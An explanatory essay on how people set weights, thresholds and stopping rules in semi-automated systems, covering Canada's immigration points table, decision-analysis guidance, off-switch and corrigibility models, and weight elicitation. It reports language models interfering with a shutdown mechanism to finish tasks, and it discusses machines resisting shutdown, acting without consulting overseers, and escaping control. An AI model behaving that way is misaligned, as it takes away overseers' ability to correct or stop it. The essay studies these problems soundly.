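# Who sets the weights and the stopping point: human calibration of reward functions in semi-automated systems

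## What do people set in a semi-automated system?

A semi-automated system computes or carries out decisions by rule while people set, adjust or overrule parts of it. Canada ranks would-be immigrants by a points total and invites only those near the top to apply for permanent residence. The United States long ranked patients waiting for donor lungs by a number known as the lung allocation score. A self-driving car chooses among manoeuvres by comparing the numbers its software attaches to their expected results. A computer does the arithmetic in all of these, but somebody has decided which things count, how much each of them counts, and when the process ends. Calibration is the work of adjusting those choices until the results match what people judge right. (Forecasters use the same word for matching stated probabilities to observed frequencies, which is a different matter.)

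The formula that scores outcomes has different names in different fields. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial to collect as much numerical reward as it can, researchers call it a reward function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list related terms from other fields: control engineers minimise a cost, evolutionary computing uses fitness, and utility theorists use utility. "Reward function" can stand for all of them, including a points table for immigrants.

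A reward function takes a set of attributes as input, each a single measured quantity. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe how a designer could choose them for a car journey. The designer lists what people want from the trip and asks why each item matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both about time, which can be measured in seconds. "Drive smoothly" is about passenger discomfort, which no instrument measures directly, so the designer uses a measurable proxy, such as a satisfaction rating.

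Raw measurements usually need converting before anyone can add them up, and people choose the conversion too. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, gives the example of a crisis response centre scored on how many calls it can handle an hour. On a hundred-point scale, an increase from 80 calls to 100 adds 50 points, while an increase from 180 to 200 adds about 10.

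A weight is the number that sets how much a given change in one attribute counts against changes in the others. A threshold is a level at which the treatment of a case changes. Some thresholds are part of the score. In the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) criteria*, an applicant gets full marks for age from 20 to 29 and none from 45 onwards, but a 45-year-old can make up the lost points with a doctorate or better French. Other thresholds remove a case before scores are added up. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* tells officials to discard any option that falls below the minimum on a critical success factor, however good the rest of it is.

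People also set terminal conditions and stopping rules. A terminal condition is a state of the world that ends a task, as arrival or a crash ends a drive. In reinforcement learning, the designer has to write it into the problem along with the rewards. A stopping rule determines when to halt a process such as a search, a clinical trial or a training run. For example, an engineer might end a self-driving car's training once its improvement levels off. People may fix the stopping rule beforehand or leave it to judgement.

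### The linear score

The commonest way to combine attributes is to multiply each by its weight and add the products:

score = (weight₁ × attribute₁) + (weight₂ × attribute₂) + … + (weightₙ × attributeₙ)

Suppose two patients compete for one place in a treatment programme, and the programme scores each of them from 0 to 1 on urgency and on expected benefit. Patient A has urgency 0.9 and benefit 0.4, while patient B has urgency 0.5 and benefit 0.7.

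| Weight on urgency | Weight on benefit | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 3/7 (about 0.43) | 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

If w is the urgency weight, the benefit weight is 1 − w. A is ahead by 0.4 on urgency and behind by 0.3 on benefit, so A's lead is 0.4w − 0.3(1 − w), or 0.7w − 0.3. That lead is zero at the crossing point, w = 3/7. Anyone who sets w above 3/7 treats A first and anyone who sets it below treats B first, even though the patients' condition is the same.

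Small changes in weights matter outside toy cases too. The UK government guidance works through an example with four policy options scored on four criteria. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Changing the weights to 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The guidance treats the switch as a reason for the group to discuss the trade-off again, which seems right, given that C leads by only half a point.

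A weight can be read as a rate of exchange. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a patient who loses 0.1 of urgency needs 0.15 more benefit to keep the same score. The Canadian table contains hundreds of such rates, though nobody wrote them down as rates. For example, an applicant without a spouse loses 11 points on turning 41, which offsets most of the 15 points gained by holding a master's degree instead of a bachelor's.

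Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A leads by 0.70 to 0.58. Multiplying both weights by ten changes the scores to 7.0 and 5.8, but A still leads, and the same holds for any positive multiplier. In Shi and Knox's geometric terms, only the direction of the weight vector matters. Two attributes therefore require setting one number, and ten attributes require nine. Analysts usually make the weights sum to 1 for convenience. If the system uses a fixed pass mark, anyone who multiplies the weights by ten must also multiply the pass mark by ten.

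Simple addition also assumes that the rate of exchange between any two attributes doesn't depend on the level of a third, which decision analysts call mutual preferential independence. The Government Analysis Function's guide says this assumption may not hold if a person asked to compare two criteria answers "it depends". Its usual remedy is to redefine the criteria until the dependence goes away. Canada instead built some of the dependence into its table, which awards points for foreign work experience only in combination with good English or French, or with work experience in Canada.

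### Why a weight needs a range

The weights 0.6 and 0.4 have meaning only once someone has defined what 0 and 1 stand for on each scale. Suppose the treatment programme stretches both scales to fit the two patients, giving 0 to the lower score and 1 to the higher. A now has urgency 1 and benefit 0, and B has the reverse. With weights of 0.45 on urgency and 0.55 on benefit, A leads by 0.625 to 0.610 on the original scales, but B leads by 0.55 to 0.45 on the stretched ones.

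Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the correction for attributes whose value rises in a straight line. When a scale's range shrinks from R to r, its weight must be multiplied by r/R. The stretched urgency scale covers 0.4 of the old one and the stretched benefit scale 0.3, so the weights become 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 and 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are about 0.52 and 0.48, and A leads again. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 British government manual, the choice between a wide scale and a stretched one should make no difference to the ranking, which is true as long as the weights are adjusted to match the scales.

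Monat gives an example of weighting price without considering how little the prices differ. A buyer is choosing among three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each, then rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 10. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, scores 10 on price and wins with a total of 7.0, against 4.1 for a Saturn and 3.0 for an Accord. Yet the Accord is better than the Cavalier on everything else and costs only $200 more. The r/R rule cuts the weight on price to about 0.18, and the Accord then wins easily.

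So asking whether safety is more important than price is not enough to set a weight. The UK government guidance gives the example of choosing a family car. Most buyers would call safety very important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it does little to distinguish them. A safety weight of 5 per cent could therefore mean that an agency neglected safety or that it was comparing options that hardly differed in it.

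### Where a person can act

In a semi-automated system, people can adjust the reward function before anyone uses it, adjust it after results come in, or intervene in a single case.

In Canada's points table, officials set the function itself. They chose the attributes and the points before the first ranking and have kept changing them. A job offer earned senior managers 200 points and other skilled workers 50 until the government removed those points on 25 March 2025. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's 2026 discussion paper, *Consultations on Reforms to Express Entry’s Federal High Skilled Programs*, gives fraud as the reason. Job-offer points returned on 3 November 2026, but only for high-wage occupations, and are worth 50, 70 or 100. Such a revision affects everyone in the pool, and the government paused invitation rounds while the system recalculated the points in existing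 profiles.

Knox and colleagues describe a bad way of revising a learning system's rewards after the fact, in which a designer keeps adjusting them until one particular program performs well. They accept a change to the task's true reward when watching the system has changed the designer's understanding of what the reward should measure. The fraud in job offers seems to be such a case, since it showed that a job offer was a poorer proxy than officials had supposed.

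In an override, by contrast, a person sets aside the system's output in one case but leaves the function unchanged, so an identical case would get the same output again. *Multi-criteria analysis* describes a large override from the 1980s. Analysts scored five possible US sites for nuclear waste, and the Department of Energy then chose the sites ranked first, third and fifth for further study. There was a reason to depart from the top three, since studying two very similar sites wastes money. But when the decision analyst Ralph Keeney looked for the best combination of sites, it still did not include the fifth-ranked one. Congress investigated, and opponents filed 46 lawsuits.

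Much of the disagreement about "human oversight" comes from failing to distinguish between these places. A hospital director may be right that people control the treatment programme, because a committee of doctors chose the weights. A nurse may also be right that nobody controls it, because no one on the ward can move B ahead of A.

The vocabulary in the research literature is also unclear. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call it "vexingly ambiguous" and propose to sort it by what a person's action causes. A gate is a person whose contribution is required for any decision to come out, while a switch is a person who can redirect a process that would otherwise run without them. Switches come in three kinds that match the three places fairly well. "Anticipatory" control sets limits before the system operates, "asynchronous" control reviews past results and adjusts parameters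 for the future, and "synchronous" control steps in before a particular output takes effect. The difference matters because a self-driving car's emergency brake, for example, acts too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, but a person can still set the distance at which it triggers.

Their scheme also covers a case that a simple list of three places would miss. An official who must click "approve" on every file is a gate, but may be a useless one if the official never reads the files. Baum and Laux think European law encourages people to confuse this kind of gate with effective oversight. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation is about decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many lawyers read it as requiring a person inside each decision. Article 14 of the EU's later AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which means people must be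 able to notice and correct errors. An official who approves every file without reading it could satisfy the wording of Article 22 without meeting the requirements of Article 14.

Other papers define human oversight differently. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that oversight can happen at design time, at run time or at later inspection, but covers only run time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also counts retraining and redesign. It separates "real-time" oversight, such as a radiologist correcting a machine-written report on one patient, from "systemic" oversight, in which developers watch results over many patients and recalibrate the tool. Nobody has counted how many disputes arise from these differing definitions, and Baum and Laux deliberately did not do a broad literature review. Still, readers learn little from a claim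 that a system is "under human oversight" unless it specifies which of these things a person can do.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Two people who want different patients treated first may disagree about the patients' conditions or about the weights. One may think that A's condition is less urgent than the file suggests. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A loses the lead if the true urgency is below 0.7 instead of 0.9. Records of similar patients are relevant to this disagreement because it concerns what will happen to A without treatment. The other person may accept every number in the file but think that urgency deserves less than 3/7 of the weight. Patient records cannot settle that disagreement because it concerns what the outcomes are worth.

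Decision analysts build this separation into their procedure. The Government Analysis Function asks subject-matter experts to report how each option performs without including their own preferences. A different group, the "decision stakeholders", supplies the preferences. One person may belong to both groups, but in two distinct roles. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) argued in *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* that policy-makers who don't separate facts from values waste knowledge and quarrel needlessly.

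Canada's discussion paper shows how easily findings of fact can be confused with choices about goals. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada reports that immigrants at level 6 on the national language scale tend to earn 8 per cent more than those at levels 4 and 5, and that having a sibling in Canada is a relatively weak predictor of economic success. The paper then considers removing the points for siblings, which these findings support only if the points exist to select high earners. The title of the government's announcement of the new scoring, *Canada refocusing Express Entry on top talent that drives economic growth* (2026), states roughly that aim. Someone who thinks immigration policy should also help families live near one another can accept all the earnings data and still keep the 15 points for siblings, which remained in the table after the November 2026 changes.

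French is a more mixed case. Canada introduced extra points for it in 2017, partly to sustain French-speaking minority communities, so a weak link with earnings is not enough reason to drop them. The department's better argument is that separate invitation rounds for French speakers have served that purpose more effectively since 2023. This is a factual claim about how best to support those communities, so someone who cares a great deal about them could accept it and agree to drop the points.

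The separation is never perfect, because choosing what to measure also involves values. The same paper proposed awarding high-wage points based on the typical wage of an occupation instead of the applicant's own pay. This was partly because individual earnings reflect differences between men and women and between regions, and because some people might work excessive hours in low-wage jobs to show a high income. An economist can estimate how well either measure predicts later earnings, but whether to give up some accuracy to avoid penalising women is a value judgement. Officials make that judgement when they define the attribute, before they set any weights.

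## Why should people decide the weights and the stopping point?

A computer could set its own weights by trying many values and keeping those that gave the best results, and it could stop when further work no longer raised its score. The four main arguments for leaving these choices to people are that data cannot settle which trade-off is right, that the people affected need someone who can answer for the choice, that the written objective probably leaves something out, and that some mistakes are permanent. Each faces a serious objection.

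### Data and trade-offs

As in the dispute over patients A and B, records of what happens to patients can't establish how much each outcome should count. Analysts might find that lowering the urgency weight from 0.6 to 0.4 increases the total years of life but also the number of patients who die waiting. Having a computer search for the best weight doesn't resolve whether that change is an improvement, because the search needs a measure of "best", and any such measure already assumes how many years of life count as much as one death on the list.

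Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, expresses this division as a formula. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf while a floor operator supervises. The value of the grab is the probability of each outcome times what that outcome is worth, added up over all outcomes. The robot's sensors supply the probabilities, and the operator supplies what each outcome is worth. If the shelf is sound, there is an 80 per cent chance of an unusually fast pick (worth 500), a 15 per cent chance of a fast but slightly misaligned one (worth 200) and a 5 per cent chance of an ordinary one (worth 0), so the total is 430. If a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, the most likely outcome is a toppled stack, worth −1,000 to the operator, and the total is −840. Better sensors would improve the probabilities, but they could not show how bad a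 toppled stack is relative to how good a fast pick is.

One might object that a program could infer the weights from people's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to do this by finding the reward function that would explain a person's choices. If this works, nobody has to decide on a weight.

A person's choices narrow the possible weights, but often not by much. A doctor who treats A before B shows only that urgency deserves more than 3/7 of the weight, so any weight from about 0.43 to 1 still fits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related result for an observer choosing between two possible goals. If a person's action is the best one under both goals, the observer cannot become certain of the right goal from seeing it, even if the person never makes mistakes. For example, suppose the action is the only best one under the first goal but ties with one other under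 the second. An observer who began at 50 per cent should then be about 67 per cent confident in the first goal. If the same actions are always best under both goals, watching for longer won't help the observer tell the goals apart.

A program that saw the doctor choose between many different pairs of patients could narrow down the weight much further, but someone would still have to tell it which choices to count. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog essay on machines that learn human values, gives the example of a writer who spends the day rewriting and deleting an article while cursing at the keyboard. A program that took this behaviour literally would infer a preference for deleting articles. Behaviour alone cannot supply a rule for separating what people value from their mistakes and bad moods. When a program learns weights from choices,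 people therefore have to decide on that rule of inference instead of a number.

### Who answers for the result

Because data has limits, a value judgement has to enter somewhere, but those limits don't determine whose judgement it should be. The argument from accountability is that a person who loses a job or a loan because of a weight should be able to ask for a defence of it from someone who has the power to change it.

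Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States about human and automated decisions. They recruited the participants online between April and August 2025 and randomly assigned each to one of four scenarios: setting a medical insurance premium, hiring, deciding the length of a prison sentence, or setting a mortgage rate. In each scenario, either employees or an automated system would judge a relevant risk, such as the chance that a prisoner would reoffend. Participants rated both arrangements on a five-point scale from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable, and explained their ratings in their own words.

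| Setting | Found human decisions acceptable | Found automated decisions acceptable | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% | 0.57 |
| Mortgage rate | 72.5% | 46.2% | 0.59 |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% | 0.17 |
| Insurance premium | 49% | 48% | no significant difference |

The effect size is a rank-biserial correlation, which would be 0 if participants favored neither arrangement overall and 1 if everyone who rated the two differently preferred the human one. Participants showed a strong preference for the human arrangement in hiring and mortgages, a weak one in sentencing, and no preference for it in insurance. In sentencing, fewer than half of the participants found either arrangement acceptable.

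The written comments help explain the ratings. Many participants wanted a person who could look beyond the record, for example when an immigrant or gig worker has not had time to build a long credit history. One complained that an unexplained risk score would weaken "the ability to appeal an unfair decision". But participants also worried about employees' prejudices, moods and sales quotas, and many thought a machine would be more consistent.

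The survey gives the accountability argument limited support. It measured how acceptable people found each kind of decision, not what anyone owes them. Its questions were also about who should judge individual cases, and someone could want a human loan officer but be happy for a statistician to set the scoring formula. The cases were hypothetical, and all the participants lived in one country.

In another part of the survey, more relevant to weights, participants chose between versions of the automated system that traded some of one good for more of another. When the choice was between correct results and equal treatment of groups, majorities put correct results first in every setting, from 68 per cent in hiring to 80 per cent in sentencing. However, the survey described unequal treatment as favouring brunettes, and people might well be less tolerant of a system that favoured a race or a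 sex.

Whether most participants put equal treatment or privacy first varied with the type of decision. Privacy here meant that an employee could not find out whether a person's sensitive record was in the system's training data. Equal treatment came first for 76 per cent of participants in hiring and 63 per cent in sentencing, but privacy came first for 60 per cent in mortgages and 54 per cent in insurance. A designer who copied the weights from a hiring system into a mortgage system would have gone against the majority. The type of decision may not fully explain the difference, because the sensitive record also changed, from a criminal record in hiring to a mental health problem in insurance.

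Even if people deserve someone answerable, adding a person to the process may not provide one. The opinion article *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) cites research showing that human oversight policies often fail to prevent harm or to make clear who is accountable. An official might, for example, approve every file unread. Banks argues that good oversight depends on how the professionals who use a system relate to one another, to its developers and to the people it affects. A risk score that looks certain, for instance, may discourage a professional from asking a colleague for a second opinion. Banks wants professionals to work with developers to choose data and monitor models.

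Banks does not test whether this would reduce errors, but it points to a better form of the accountability argument. The person who signs off a case usually had no say in the weights and cannot change them, so is poorly placed to answer for them. The people who set the weights can answer for them, provided everyone knows who they are and they have to give reasons.

### The off-switch game

These two arguments would hold even if a reward function did exactly what its designers intended, but often it doesn't because they left something out. For example, a function that scores a car journey only on time and comfort gives no credit for letting an ambulance pass. Designers who suspect such an omission have a reason to keep a person who can reject the system's decisions.

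*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. It responds to a worry about capable machines that co-author Stuart Russell sums up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine that maximises a fixed objective usually scores less if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch.

In the game, a robot is considering an action and has three options:

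- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The person then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain whether an action would be good or bad. The person knows, but cannot write that knowledge down as a complete formula.

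Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to someone who never makes mistakes, that person allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e, which contributes 6(1 − e), and the bad action goes ahead with probability e, which contributes −4e. The total is 6 − 10e. Deferring beats acting when this total is greater than 2, so the person must be wrong less than 40 per cent of the time.

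If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e. Deferring is now better only if the person is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 − 10e | 20% |
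| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, the robot should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. The case for deference therefore weakens as the robot's confidence rises or the person becomes less reliable. The same comparison applies when a hospital decides whether a nurse should check a computer's ranking, so the argument doesn't depend on robots that resist being switched off.

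Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that deferring to a person who always chooses correctly is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. A robot that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

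The switch is useful because the person's decision carries information. If the person pressed it at random, deferring would never beat the better of acting and switching off. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any pattern of beliefs and allow different error rates for good and bad actions. Someone who approves everything, for instance, makes no errors on good actions but is wrong about every bad one. In the first example, deferring to that person is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as having nobody there.

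Designers can't strengthen the case for deference just by making the robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### When the machine knows things the person does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that the best plan can have the machine sometimes act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

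Their example is a program that deletes files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the program knows whether its code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the program always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the program instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user knows that any code they are asked about is modern, and the average rises to 1.75.

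Better communication is an alternative to letting the machine decide more for itself. If the program told the user which code it had, the user could approve the two good combinations and block the two bad ones, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. Partial communication is less dependable, and in some cases it means that the machine defers less under the best plan.

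Tong's warehouse robot example shows that an off switch is of little use when poor communication keeps the operator from learning when to press it. The robot can detect that the bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of such a hazard. For the operator, the grab has an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so the operator would approve it. Since asking carries a penalty and would only lead to approval, the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack comes down. If both worked on the understanding that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the operator would treat the question as a warning and stop the grab.

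### What happens when the machine finishes learning?

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only new source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide. Suppose the robot could investigate and find out for certain whether the action is good, but doing so reduced the payoff by c. It would then act only if the action was good, which is worth 6 − c, while deferring is worth 6 − 10e. If the person is wrong 10 per cent of the time (e = 0.1), investigating is better than deferring whenever c is less than 1.

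This is the basis of the "fully updated deference" objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer only while the person can still teach it something. Once it has learned all it can, that reason disappears, and a machine that foresees this may resist being switched off in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with a program whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The program is uncertain about the colour, so it asks. Once told "red", it goes ahead with red paperclips.

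The loss of deference may do little harm if the machine has learned people's values correctly, since it will do what they want. The danger is that it finishes learning with high confidence in the wrong values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error could cause this. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the paper's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. Its reward formula is right nine times in ten, but otherwise has a plus sign where there should be a minus, which makes the machine value the risky action at either 2 or 54.

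The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person says, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. Half the time the true value is −50. This happens in 5 per cent of all cases and lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative. A shutdown option makes no difference, because the machine also values the risky action above 0.

Carey then considers a machine with a built-in rule to shut down on command. The person tells it to take the safe action and shuts it down if it takes the risky path. This arrangement is worth 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth, or 0.9 on average. The protection fails if the machine can find a route that avoids the points where the command works. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

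Russell replied to the fully updated deference objection in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that a method for learning values is real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing the root of a huge number. He also maintained that the machine would let people switch it off, since it begins with weak beliefs and revises them gradually. Yudkowsky agreed that learning values is easier than writing them all down, but he argued that a machine that learns the wrong values is no easier to stop just because it was trying to learn human ones.

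Russell's reply works best while the machine is still learning. At 60 per cent confidence, deferring is worthwhile even if the person is wrong more than a third of the time. The reply is much weaker once the machine is confident, and Yudkowsky seems right that the source of its confidence doesn't matter. Unless designers are sure that learning will produce the right result, they need a form of human authority that doesn't shrink as the machine's confidence grows.

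### Human authority as a fixed rule

Much of the recent formal work tries to provide such an authority. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes a machine that is already trying to do what the person wants, and that building such a machine is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it will accept changes to the goal.

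The reward for shutting down has to depend on what the person has asked for. Carey notes that a machine given a large reward for shutting down in all cases would do so even when it was working properly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, make obeying the shutdown instruction strictly more important than any task. With an ordinary weight, a large enough gain on the task could outweigh disobedience. Under strict priority, the task matters only when the options are equal on obedience.

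Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gets the same effect with ordinary weights by limiting how much the task can be worth. The machine has five goals in order of importance: waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding effects that are hard to reverse, and doing the task. In a simplified version with only the first and last goals, suppose the task is always worth between −10 and 10. A bonus of 11 for waiting and a penalty of 11 for acting without permission are then enough to make the machine wait. Acting without permission could gain at most 20 on the task, but it would always lose 22, because the machine would miss the bonus and incur the penalty.

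This rule can lose value when the machine's confidence is justified. Suppose the machine is 95 per cent sure that an action is right, and the person is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If the 95 per cent is accurate, deferring is worth 7.5 and acting is worth 9, so the rule loses 1.5. If the true probability is only 60 per cent, deferring is worth 4 and acting is worth 2, so the rule gains 2. On these numbers, deferring is better on average only if the machine is overconfident in more than about 43 per cent of such cases, which is a demanding condition when mistakes are this small.

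Nayebi also proves that obedience and good results are logically independent, since an obedient machine can do harm if the person in charge makes poor decisions, and a disobedient one can do good. To prove that his design benefits people on average, he has to assume a vigilant person who stops the machine whenever the evidence favours stopping. A fixed rule therefore protects people's authority, but the results still depend on how well people use that authority.

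Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person's reliability is harder to judge because people sometimes face two options they cannot rank. If a system forces them to choose, they may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a machine built on the assumption that everyone has a complete ranking will treat this as irrational. That raises the person's apparent error rate, which weakens the case for deferring to them in the off-switch calculation. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would avoid counting indecision as error.

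A rule in the mathematics also differs from an instruction in a prompt. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned language models that starting their next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally take precedence over a user's.

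*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead relies on incentives that the designer sets to make a machine defer. The machine repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, while a supervisor chooses whether to trust it or check. If the designer sets the incentives correctly, any increase in autonomy that benefits the machine cannot make the person worse off. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the machine learned to ask for help near the lava and move alone elsewhere, and it completed its task without a safety violation. The approach also reduced violations in simulated office and household tasks, but a language model played the supervisor there, so the result is only weak evidence of how well human supervisors would do.

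### Mistakes that cannot be reversed

In the calculations so far, a bad action loses as much as a good one gains. Suppose instead that the bad outcome is permanent and worth −100, while the good one is still worth 10. With 95 per cent confidence, acting is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 14.5e, where e is the person's error rate. Deferring is now better if e is below about 34 per cent, compared with 5 per cent before. Even a fairly unreliable person is worth consulting when the possible loss is this large.

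Permanent harm also prevents the usual way of improving a reward function, which is to watch the results and adjust the weights. Canada could withdraw its points for job offers after finding fraud, but revising a function can't help a patient who has already died because of it. Small risks also add up. If each decision carries a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm, the chance of at least one such harm in 100 independent decisions is about 63 per cent. Overman and Bayati raise the most extreme concern, that people could permanently lose control of powerful AI systems, with catastrophic results.

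However, stopping can do harm. The off-switch game gives switching off a value of 0, but a self-driving car that stops dead in the fast lane may cause a crash. If switching off is instead worth −8, and the action again has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, then deferring to a person who is wrong with probability e is worth 2.8 − 11.6e, while acting is still worth 2. Deferring is then better only if the person is wrong less than about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when switching off is worth 0. The power to stop a system is worth much less when stopping is nearly as dangerous as carrying on.

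The best reply is to make stopping safer. A car can pull over instead of braking in its lane, and a training run can save its progress so engineers can resume it later. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt made this a separate requirement in 2023. Under that requirement, a shutdown should not itself cause harm, and the machine should keep people informed enough to ask for one when it would help. If a system can stop safely, a mistaken shutdown mainly wastes time. Designers have to build in a safe way to stop before the system starts, because a person facing an emergency can only use the ways of stopping that already exist.

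People can also lose the ability to stop a system even if it doesn't resist. Overman and Bayati distinguish machines that deliberately escape control from cases where people come to trust a machine too much, or can't check its decisions because there are too many or they are too complex. A supervisor in these cases still has the off switch but may approve nearly everything.

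## How are weights worked out from people's judgements?

Few people know offhand whether urgency should get 0.4 or 0.6 of the weight in a treatment programme. Analysts therefore use elicitation methods, in which they ask people easier questions and calculate the weights from the answers. They can ask directly how much each attribute matters, or have people choose between outcomes and infer the weights from the choices.

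### Dividing up 100 points

The most direct method is to have people share out 100 points among the attributes. *Multi-criteria analysis* illustrates this with an imaginary family, the Joneses, choosing among seven toasters. They give 30 points to price, 25 to an adjustable slot, 15 each to even toasting and a warming rack, 10 to freedom from drawbacks and 5 to a reheat setting. Each toaster has a score from 0 to 100 on every attribute, and its overall score is the weighted average of these. A Tefal wins with 70, and a Kenwood comes second with 61.

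The method works only if people consider how much the options differ when they assign points. Fred Jones cares most about even toasting, but his daughter points out that every toaster on the list does it well. The family therefore gives even toasting half as many points as the £12 range in price. Weighting the attributes by their general importance alone would have been the same mistake as giving safety a large weight when choosing among equally safe cars. The Government Analysis Function rejects weights chosen that way as invalid.

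A fixed budget of points can also distort the weights. The Joneses have only 15 points left for the last two attributes, even if those attributes should get more.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting asks directly about the difference between each attribute's worst and best levels, and it removes the fixed budget of points. An analyst describes an imaginary option that is at its worst level on every attribute, then asks which attribute the person would most like to raise to its best level. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The person rates every other swing against it, so a swing that is half as valuable gets 50. Dividing each rating by the total gives the weights. Ratings of 50, 100, 20 and 30 would produce the weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent in the UK government example.

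The Government Analysis Function suggests asking people to rank the swings before rating them. When asked again, people tend to give the same order, but their ratings vary more.

When the list of attributes is long, analysts first group related ones. People weight the attributes within each group and then weight the groups against each other. If road access has 0.3 of the weight within transport, and transport has 0.2 of the overall weight, road access gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of the overall weight. To keep the comparison between groups concrete, analysts represent each group by the attribute whose swing scored 100 within it.

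The weights still depend on how the analyst has drawn the scale between worst and best. For the crisis response centre, the analyst asks for the level at which going from 80 calls an hour to that level is worth as much as going from there to 200. If the answer is 100 calls, then 100 calls scores 50. Asking the same question about the ranges 80 to 100 and 100 to 200 gives the levels that score 25 and 75, and the analyst can then draw a curve through these points.

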